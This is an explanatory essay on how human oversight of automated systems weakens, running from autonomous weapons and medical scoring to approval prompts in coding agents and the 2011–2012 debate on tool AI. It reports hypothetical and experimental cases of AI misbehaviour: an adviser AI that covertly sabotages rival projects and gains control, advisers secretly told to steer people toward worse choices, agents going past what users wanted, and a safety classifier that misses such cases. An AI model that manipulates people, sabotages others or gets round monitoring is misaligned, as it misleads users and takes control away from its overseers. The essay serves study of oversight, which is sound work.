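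Sotala and Yampolskiy argued from the examples of weapons and trading algorithms that autonomous systems are likely to increasingly dominate any broad domain with "high stakes, adversarial decision making and a need to act rapidly". They added that if opponents are both automating, an arms race follows in which each side may have little choice but to give the machines more and more control. They named company management and fraud detection as other fields where this could happen.

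This rule depends mostly on the need to act rapidly. When the time available is shorter than a person's reaction time, even a well-intentioned owner must either let the machine act or do without it. But much of war is slow. A drone crew may watch a building for hours before deciding whether to attack it, and a few more minutes of checking would rarely lose the battle. The rule is therefore convincing for parts of warfare, such as stopping missiles, but weak as a forecast about warfare as a whole.

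An adversary matters because it can take away the option of slowing down. Two friendly hospitals could agree to give their doctors more time, but an enemy will fire its missile when it likes. Adversaries also give commanders a reason to distrust automation, since they will look for ways to fool it. A program that always treats a certain flight path as a missile invites an enemy to fake that flight path and use up the interceptors. (Sarao's fake orders did something similar to trading programs.)

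High stakes are the doubtful part of the rule. They increase the harm from a wrong decision as well as from a late one, and can increase it more. In high-frequency trading, a single purchase gains a couple of dollars, so firms can tolerate many mistakes. The U.S. Air Force withdrew the Patriot's firing authority because each mistake killed people on its own side. If high stakes alone led to automation, nuclear weapons would be the first candidates, yet the Air Force singled out nuclear strike as a mission where the technology might be ready before the safeguards were.

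The rule also leaves out how easy it is to recognize a target. The automatic logic that had suited Safeguard became dangerous when the Army moved it to Patriot, which had to work in a crowded sky. A more accurate rule would predict autonomous systems where acting slowly would do more harm than the machine's mistakes. The outcome would then depend on how reliable the machines are, and since AI has been getting more reliable, more decisions should become automatic.

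### Why commanders might refuse

Many people close to the military doubted that it wanted such weapons. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), a Hoover Institution essay, the law professors Anderson and Waxman wrote that there were no known plans to take people out of the firing loop of American drones, and that the military apparently saw no reason to do so. Anderson and Waxman still expected autonomous weapons to arrive in small steps.

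Commanders have selfish reasons to be careful. An autonomous weapon may attack its own side faster than anyone can intervene. Sauer argued in *Stopping Killer Robots* that this risk gives armed forces an incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions as a fail-safe. The Patriot case supports him, although the Air Force acted only after two shootdowns. Commanders also want their weapons to follow a plan, and a drone that chooses its own targets may spoil an operation even if every target is legitimate.

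The United States put some of this caution into policy in November 2012, when the defence department issued Directive 3000.09. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but, as the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* observed, leaves open what is appropriate. It does not require a human in the loop, though it is often described as doing so. An officer who chooses the area, the type of target and the hours in which a weapon may operate could be exercising such judgment without seeing any individual attack.

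The directive allowed human-supervised systems for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they did not select people as targets. Human Rights Watch (2013) considered these systems comparable to the Phalanx and Iron Dome. Senior officials had to approve most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force, before development and again before use. The January 2023 revision kept both the senior review and the phrase about human judgment.

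Critics saw large gaps in the directive. Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, read it as an effort to calm the public and head off restrictions. Gubrud (2015) pointed to the weapons the directive classed as semi-autonomous. These may automate every step from finding and ranking targets to aiming and firing, as long as a person gives some form of "go", and that person can easily end up approving attacks without really judging them.

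The directive shows that a large military power may accept delays and paperwork to keep some control over its weapons. But it is a policy that the department can rewrite, and it puts no limits on rivals. Sparrow thought a global treaty might be the only way to prevent the development, because competition between states drives it.

### Could there be a "flash war"?

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who had played a leading role in writing the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, worried that two sides' systems could start a "flash war", which he compared to the 2010 stock market flash crash. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drones. One drone mistakes an opposing drone's sharp turn for an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire within a second, nearby systems join in, and neither government learns of the fighting until ships have sunk.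 Each program may have worked as designed, as in 2010, but there is no equivalent of a stock exchange that can pause the fighting.

War has some limits on escalation that markets lack. A trading program can keep sending orders, but a missile takes time to fly and a drone carries only a few weapons, so the first exchange would end when the weapons ran out of ammunition or targets in range. Leaders could then decide whether to continue. Armed forces can also restrict automatic fire to incoming munitions, as with the C-RAM. Two systems that shoot only at munitions can't start a war with each other unless one makes a mistake like the Patriot's. Sauer's point also applies, since no commander wants his own drones to start a war without his knowledge.

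Given these replies, a full-scale war within seconds is unlikely, at least with physical weapons. The replies are weaker for cyberattacks, which involve no flight time. There is also still the milder danger that machines begin a fight which people then feel unable to stop. The allies could treat the lost Tornado as an accident because they trusted each other. If the Patriot had shot down a hostile country's plane during a crisis, that country's government might not have believed it was an accident.

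### Ukraine, Washington and the UN up to December 2026

The war in Ukraine has tested Sparrow's argument about communication links on a large scale. Both armies jam the radio signals that control small attack drones, often just before impact. Developers responded with software that lets the pilot pick a target on the screen and keeps the drone following it after the signal fails. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

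An advantage of that size is hard for any army to refuse, and accepting it was a small step because a person still chose the target. Both sides have also kept human pilots by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it shows that engineers can sometimes protect the pilot's link to the drone instead of removing the pilot.

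In the United States, the AI supplier Anthropic tried to keep a person in the loop. It had a contract with the defence department but refused to let its model, Claude, be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, but that the leading AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to power them. The department said that it had no interest in using the company's models for such weapons, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses were acceptable. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

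The dispute was about who sets the limits, since neither party said it wanted Claude to run such weapons now. It is still a clear example of competitive pressure on a developer, because OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out directing autonomous weapons.

An international ban would remove part of that pressure. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons, and they gave their expert group until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The talks require consensus, so any government can block an agreement. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) attributed the slow progress partly to the military value of autonomy, which states are reluctant to give up while arms control in general is doing badly. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted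 166 to 3 for further consultations, but its resolutions are not binding. No treaty specifically banning autonomous weapons was in force by December 2026.

After US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in November 2024, the White House published a statement saying that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it doesn't cover conventional weapons.

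The claims about November 2026 are stronger but have less evidence behind them. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Even if both governments confirm it, "involved" could mean anything from approving every shot to choosing a missile defence's settings before the crew turns it on.

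## Medical advice and approval prompts: why human checking was expected to become a formality

A missile defence crew may have only seconds to overrule its computer, but a doctor who disagrees with a computer's advice usually has time to examine the patient again or ask a colleague. If doctors still end up doing whatever the computer recommends, lack of time can't be the whole reason. Writers on AI risk were interested in a program for intensive-care wards because it might gain control over decisions while officially only giving advice.

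### APACHE in intensive care

APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) estimates how likely an intensive-care patient is to die in hospital. The American doctor William Knaus and his colleagues published the first version in 1981. The second, from 1985, is simple enough to work out by hand. Staff take the worst value of 12 measurements from the patient's first 24 hours, such as temperature and blood pressure, and give each one points for how far it is from normal. They add points for age and chronic illness, which produces a score between 0 and 71. A formula then turns the score into a risk of death, *R*:

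ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)) = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + adjustments for the diagnosis and for emergency surgery

Without adjustments, a score of 10 means a risk of death of about 11%, a score of 20 about 36% and a score of 30 about 70%. Of 100 patients who score 20, about 36 will die, but the formula can't be used to tell which ones.

According to an informal essay on Wisdom Page, a formula is useful for scoring intensive care patients because doctors give too much weight to recent and unusual cases, while a formula can take every relevant case into account. By the essay's account, patients with higher scores stayed in intensive care and those with lower scores left.

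In 1992, Friedman and Kahn worried that once doctors trusted APACHE, acting on its recommendations might become routine, and a doctor who disagreed would find its "authority" harder and harder to challenge. Eventually, its recommendations might in effect determine clinical decisions, even though doctors would still sign off on every one.

A large American trial soon found that doctors hardly reacted to predictions of this kind, though Friedman and Kahn had feared they would be unable to resist the computer. The SUPPORT trial, published in 1995, followed 4,804 seriously ill patients in five teaching hospitals. For 2,652 of them, doctors received computer estimates of the patient's chance of surviving the next six months, from a model that used APACHE's physiological score. Specially trained nurses also encouraged these doctors and the patients' families to discuss what the patient wanted.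 None of this made a measurable difference. Doctors who got the estimates did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier, and their patients spent just as many days in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator before they died.

Hospitals later used APACHE mainly to compare intensive-care units. If the formula predicts 50 deaths in a unit and 40 patients die, the unit is doing better than expected. This gives the program some influence over managers, but far less power than it would have if it decided which patients live.

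APACHE may have been a poor example for Friedman and Kahn's argument. A doctor who accepts its estimate of a 36% risk of death still has to decide what to do next. A program that recommends a treatment leaves her less to decide. John Fox, a British researcher on medical AI, described one such program, MATE, which advised a breast cancer team in London. The team remained responsible for every decision, for professional and ethical reasons. But Fox wrote that with little more than a "flick of a switch", any decision or even the whole system could operate without human supervision.

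### The soldier and the company director

Sotala and Yampolskiy applied the worry about APACHE to oracles, AIs that only answer questions. They wrote that people who are technically in the loop may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify what the machine tells them. They also suggested that people might prefer not to check. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had observed that modern bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and obeying an AGI would protect them even better.

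Their military example came from Wallach and Allen, who had described robots that detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. A soldier who trusts the robot shoots where it points. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this soldier could be seen as carrying out the robot's orders, and that giving the robot its own gun would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. The example works best when the soldier can't see the target. If he can, he may notice that the robot is pointing at a photographer and hold his fire, which makes his role a real check.

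Sotala later applied the scenario to a company. An AI officially only advises the management, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. He called such an AI "confined but effectively in control". In his illustration, Google follows an AI strategic adviser and grows more powerful, until the adviser's suggestions become questionable and society can no longer stop the company. The adviser also writes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects.

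A perfect record justifies less trust than the managers in this story give it. If the adviser has been right 300 times out of 300, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3 in 300, or 1%, but only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. An AI with its own aims could give excellent advice on 300 product launches and bad advice on the first question that affected its own power, with nothing in its record to warn the managers.

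But the managers' fear for their jobs doesn't depend on the adviser having a perfect record. A manager who loses money by following the adviser can say that anyone would have done the same, whereas if she loses money by overruling it, the decision was hers alone. This gives her a reason to follow the adviser even when she thinks it is probably wrong. A board could change this by rewarding people who find errors or by asking a second, independent adviser, but Sotala's scenario assumes a company that does neither.

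### Evidence on why people stop checking

The doctor, the soldier and the manager might each stop checking for a different reason, so the remedies differ. Asking fewer questions would help a checker who is tired, but not one who fears blame or can't understand the work.

Automation bias is the cause that psychologists have studied longest. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid even when the gauges contradicted those instructions. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that students made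 fewer such errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy, so the bias can be reduced.

Doctors also tend to follow automated advice when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Skill gave some protection in that study, but it doesn't always. In another experiment, described in The Transmitter, 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool.

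In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training keeps doctors from accepting wrong advice from AI. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. All diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the doctors who received advice without planted errors.

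Fatigue differs in that it makes a checker worse over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed submarines, asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Doctors face a similar problem with hospital software that warns them about dangerous prescriptions. In a 2006 review of the research, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an alert that matters.

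Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. However, the researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop.

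The evidence on blame concerns doctors' incentives more than their behavior. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the bleed version, 56% sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved. The figure was 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and 50% when the AI had also missed it, which was not reliably different from the result without AI. A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason not to overrule an AI, because jurors were most likely to side against a radiologist who had done so and been wrong.

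Courts have not settled the matter. Santa Clara University's *Human AI collaboration in health care* notes that when a surgeon's intuition and an algorithm disagree, it is unclear whose opinion has more authority and who is liable for a bad outcome. Snapper (2009), in *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care*, proposed that the computer can be responsible for certain kinds of errors. Such a rule could give doctors another reason to defer to the computer.

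Finally, the checker may be unable to verify the work. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with the help of an AI agent, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had produced, and they finished less as a result. The study is small, but it shows how competitive pressure would discourage checking, because an employer who counts completed tasks would prefer the people who didn't check.

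Even a competent checker can have too much material to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company's researchers, estimated that non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. By August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

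Less human checking doesn't always mean worse results. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which included more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk. Two radiologists normally read every image, but in the AI group only one read most of them, which cut the reading work by 44%. The final results, published in 2026, showed no increase in cancers found between screenings, and radiologists in the AI group detected a larger share of the cancers at screening. Unlike an owner who stops checking out of boredom, the hospitals deliberately removed one human check where it was least useful and measured the results.

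### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers a more direct test of rubber-stamping. It writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user must click to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so they are in the loop in the strict sense.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and blamed "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

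An approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect checker will approve 97. Testing how well people check requires showing them commands they should refuse, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, judged the same commands.

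The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full result:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, which is six more than the classifier caught alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the fatigue explanation.

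The difference between people and software is too large to be due to chance, but 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how developers behave in their own work. The testers were not risking their own files or an employer's database. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session may also be partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

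The classifier's score is hard to judge without its rate of false alarms, because software that blocked every command would score 100%. The company's article on the experiment doesn't give that rate. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, Anthropic found the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't obviously permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. The company admitted that for someone who reads every prompt carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

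Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in customers letting the agent run for longer. It reported that business customers who use the automatic mode submit about 25% more finished code changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, helped attack the classifier and test the repairs, but Anthropic ran the experiment with the testers itself. Even if the counts are accurate, they support the decision the company wanted to make.

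That decision took effect on 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In late October the company began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. The classifier "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

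Many users hadn't waited for the new default. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed all the prompts or turned off the prompts for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Thousands of people were voluntarily giving up control on a small scale because approvals took time and seemed to add nothing, the same reason writers gave in the 2010s.

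The replacement, however, is better than those writers led readers to expect. The human check had already largely failed, and the company replaced it with one that works better on obvious dangers, whereas those writers imagined owners removing a human check and putting nothing in its place. The control that users gave up was partly an illusion. But they now depend on a second AI, and if it misses the same danger as the first, no person is still checking the individual commands.

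### Whether oversight decays or moves to a higher level

People who stop approving each command may still be supervising, just as a manager can stay in control of an office without reading every letter her staff send. Some data fit this view. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's interpretation was that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the military debate, this shift is described as moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

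Default settings may explain part of this. The company's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was then the default, so some users may only have been adjusting the program to their existing preferences. Also, 9% is a small share of steps for users to interrupt if the hope is that they watch every one.

Data from outside the company show that users often intervene. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, users interrupted or objected after 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification only about 3% of the time, so users started most of the interventions. They objected about as often in sessions where they left all the code-writing to the agent. Yet code from those sessions introduced security flaws at 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone. Users complained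 when they could see that the program didn't do what they wanted, but a security flaw usually has no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

The same difference probably explains why users in Anthropic's data rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. A user sees a plan once, in ordinary language, and she knows what she wants to build better than the agent does. She may be asked to approve commands fifty times, and they can be hard to read. Rejecting a plan means that she read it, but not necessarily that she spotted a danger, since she may just have wanted a different colour scheme.

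Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this to a view that engineers who study safety-critical automation have held since the early 1980s, that new automation changes people's work, and sometimes creates entirely new work, rather than simply reducing it. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found employees doing "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Hochstein noted that the agents spent more time waiting for human input than working. Employers who have paid for the agents will be tempted to cut that waiting by reducing human input, so the new kind of oversight is under the same pressure as the old one.

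Oversight at a higher level counts as control only if people make the higher-level decisions themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts.

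Each analyst used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it. The evaluation required four choices on which experts could reasonably differ. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that one was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option Claude Code would favour. They told it to argue honestly and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

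The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the agent. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar experiment with estate agents. Misleading asking prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as strongly as students' valuations, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

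These analysts weren't making mistakes, since both options were defensible. A busy expert may sensibly accept a colleague's preference when little depends on it. The agent's preference also had a less certain effect on the final recommendation, a shift of 17 points that could be chance in a group this size. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

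Trusting the agent also benefited the analysts. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the agent cut the typical time from 90 minutes to 65. A manager who saw these figures would tell her analysts to use the agent. They would make fewer errors, and it would settle most of the open questions. If thousands of analysts then relied on the same model and its preferences, their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

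The agent in that trial had no purpose behind its preferences, but Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave some of their AI advisers secret instructions to promote a worse option. Their experiment with 233 people was published in September 2026 and is described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Participants rated four options for a personal decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an adviser. The advisers with secret instructions raised the odds that people preferred a worse option about five- to eightfold, and shifted preferences in the financial decisions by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, between 76% and 87% of participants called these advisers helpful.

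This is the closest thing to a test of Sotala's corporate adviser, which managers obeyed because it had a record of success and their jobs were at risk. Neither reason applied here, yet people followed the adviser after a single conversation. However, the decisions were much smaller than a company's, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and no colleague was there to object. A board of directors would argue about a strategy.

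Oversight moves to a higher level, where it works when people know what they want and can see whether they are getting it. It is weak when they have no firm opinion beforehand, because the adviser can supply one. To counter this, Herdağdelen and colleagues called for ways to measure deference and help experts recognize it. An agent could also ask for the user's view before giving its own, or present the best case for both options. Turner suggests instructing the agent to make such choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

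The experiment with the dangerous commands also suggests a way to test human checkers and keep them attentive. Airports have long inserted fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. Hospitals and software companies could plant known errors in the same way, as could regulators where the law requires a human to review a machine's decisions. If reviewers caught only one planted error in seven, it would be clear that their approval did not amount to control.

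## Google Maps as a model for safe AI: the tool AI proposal of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky proposed making a future AGI safe by limiting it to giving advice. His model was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. But having the final say does little to protect a user who can't spot the adviser's errors. The proposal started a long argument about whether such a system would be safe and whether people would keep it limited to advice.

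### The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype and supported the Singularity Institute. Dario Amodei, who would later run Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that the institute's way of sorting AIs into "friendly" and "unfriendly" might not apply to whatever people eventually built. Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed to publish an edited transcript of the call and their emails from the following six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

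Karnofsky said on the call that if a computer can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers can make it report the results rather than act on them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe. In the extreme case, a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce its answer or test it.

Two days later Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight by running procedures that people already understood, without rewriting their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, he argued, they could build a machine that predicted far better than any human and still only calculated and reported.

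Tallinn had never considered this possibility, but by the next day he had found a weakness in it. Somebody could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly ask it for the best next step towards some goal and then take that step. In his example, the master program asks which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Together the two programs would be an agent, even though the predictor would still only answer questions.

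Karnofsky replied with the comparison to Google Maps. The user enters a destination, looks at the suggested route, and changes the request if the route is unsuitable. Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless the owner manages to connect it as the car's "master", a step Karnofsky called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Google was already working on something very similar. In October 2010 it had announced that its experimental self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take the wheel. Ten years later its sister company Waymo offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix. Karnofsky was right that this would not be easy, since it took a very rich company a decade. But plenty of reasonable people found it tempting, because a taxi firm saves a driver's wages and a commuter can read on the way to work.

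Driverless cars fit better with a weaker claim that Karnofsky made in June 2011, that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident that doing so is safe. Waymo tested its cars for years before it removed the human drivers. But this claim is only about when people let a tool act. If they let each tool act as soon as they trust it, they will end up with many agents, and safety will depend on how good their reasons for trusting them were.

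### The program, line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote his idea down as pseudocode, an outline of a program that people can read but a computer can't run. It assumes a fixed set of data and a fixed list of possible actions, and works as follows:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand the request about as well as another person would.
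2. A loop takes the possible actions one at a time.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` uses the data to work out what would happen.
4. The scoring rule gives that outcome a number.
5. If the number is the highest so far, the program stores it along with the action.
6. When the loop ends, `report` displays the stored action. The user can look at its parts and see predictions for different dates and under different assumptions.

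Suppose the user wants the quickest way to an airport, and the three possible routes take 50, 40 and 45 minutes. The program stores the first route, replaces it with the second, rejects the third and shows the second on a map.

Karnofsky thought only `prediction_function` would have to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers. He asked Tallinn which part worried him, and Tallinn chose the same one. Tallinn had already suggested a test for it, in which a user asks an extremely hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever stop running. He wanted to know what would guarantee that the attempt to answer it had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky saw no special risk, since a formula that turns data into predictions doesn't need to interact with anything outside the computer, just as people can imagine the results of an action without carrying it out.

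Tallinn also raised competitive pressure, writing on 25 May that if several groups owned such systems, each would have a strong reason to reduce the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would probably use the system's advice to develop superweapons and take over the world, and would be very unwilling to set the AI loose. This answer assumes that one owner gets far ahead of the others. In practice, several companies reached similar abilities within months of one another, as in Tallinn's scenario.

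By late June the two men had narrowed down their disagreement. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all this at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, because so many things had to be true together. Karnofsky said the summary was close enough for their purposes. He added that most of their remaining disagreement came from philosophy or "social-science type" intuitions about how people would use such an AI.

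### The case Karnofsky published in 2012

A year later Karnofsky made the distinction between tools and agents one of his main objections to the Singularity Institute's work. Both kinds of program work out which action would maximize some parameter *P*. They differ only in the last step, where the tool displays the result and the agent carries out the action.

He cited existing software as evidence that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Watson, the IBM computer that had recently beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could just as well display its top candidates with a score for each. He also believed, though less confidently, that intelligence itself involves scoring several possible actions before taking any of them. If the scoring is a distinct part of the code, programmers can leave out the instruction to act.

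The claim that a tool has no motives follows from how the two programs differ in their last step. The agent's program does whatever scores highest, so the program as a whole maximizes *P*. The tool's program calculates what would maximize *P* and then prints a summary, and it isn't maximizing any score that a misleading summary would raise. Karnofsky therefore considered it a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He thought the institute's writers instead imagined an oracle as an agent with its own goals that people had locked in a box.

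Finally, Karnofsky argued that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, since practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. He had told Tallinn that anyone who expected AGI to work differently should have to explain why.

The post also contains a small example of people choosing to give up control. Some people had objected that a tool may need to collect new data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could propose what to collect and let people decide. Over time, they could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had clearly proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but a manager stops checking stock orders through the same process, and the post doesn't explain where it would end.

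### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in June 2012 that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and not a design, and that making a tool safe would take almost the same skills as making an agent safe. He didn't claim that a tool was the wrong thing to build. Karnofsky's program had to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, choose a plan and explain it. Yudkowsky called these four components "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they worked.

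Planning is harder than the loop suggests because no computer can try every possible action. Google Maps, for example, uses shortcuts to find a good route without examining every one. The resulting plan depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request. Yudkowsky also doubted that faster hardware running a human-like method of prediction would be enough. Researchers took about 30 years to prove that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and they did it by inventing new algorithms and running them on a cluster of computers. To outdo them, a machine would have to invent and write its own programs, which would make it much less like a route planner.

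The explanation may also be impossible to check. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can work out by thought alone whether the protein will fold as predicted.

The strength of this objection depends on the question. Researchers can make the protein and test it on cells without following the AI's reasoning, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. Nobody can run a similar trial of a 20-year plan to reform a country's economy.

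Requiring the AI to give answers that people understand doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to define a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that there is no cure and that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and ends his life. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the forecast was correct.

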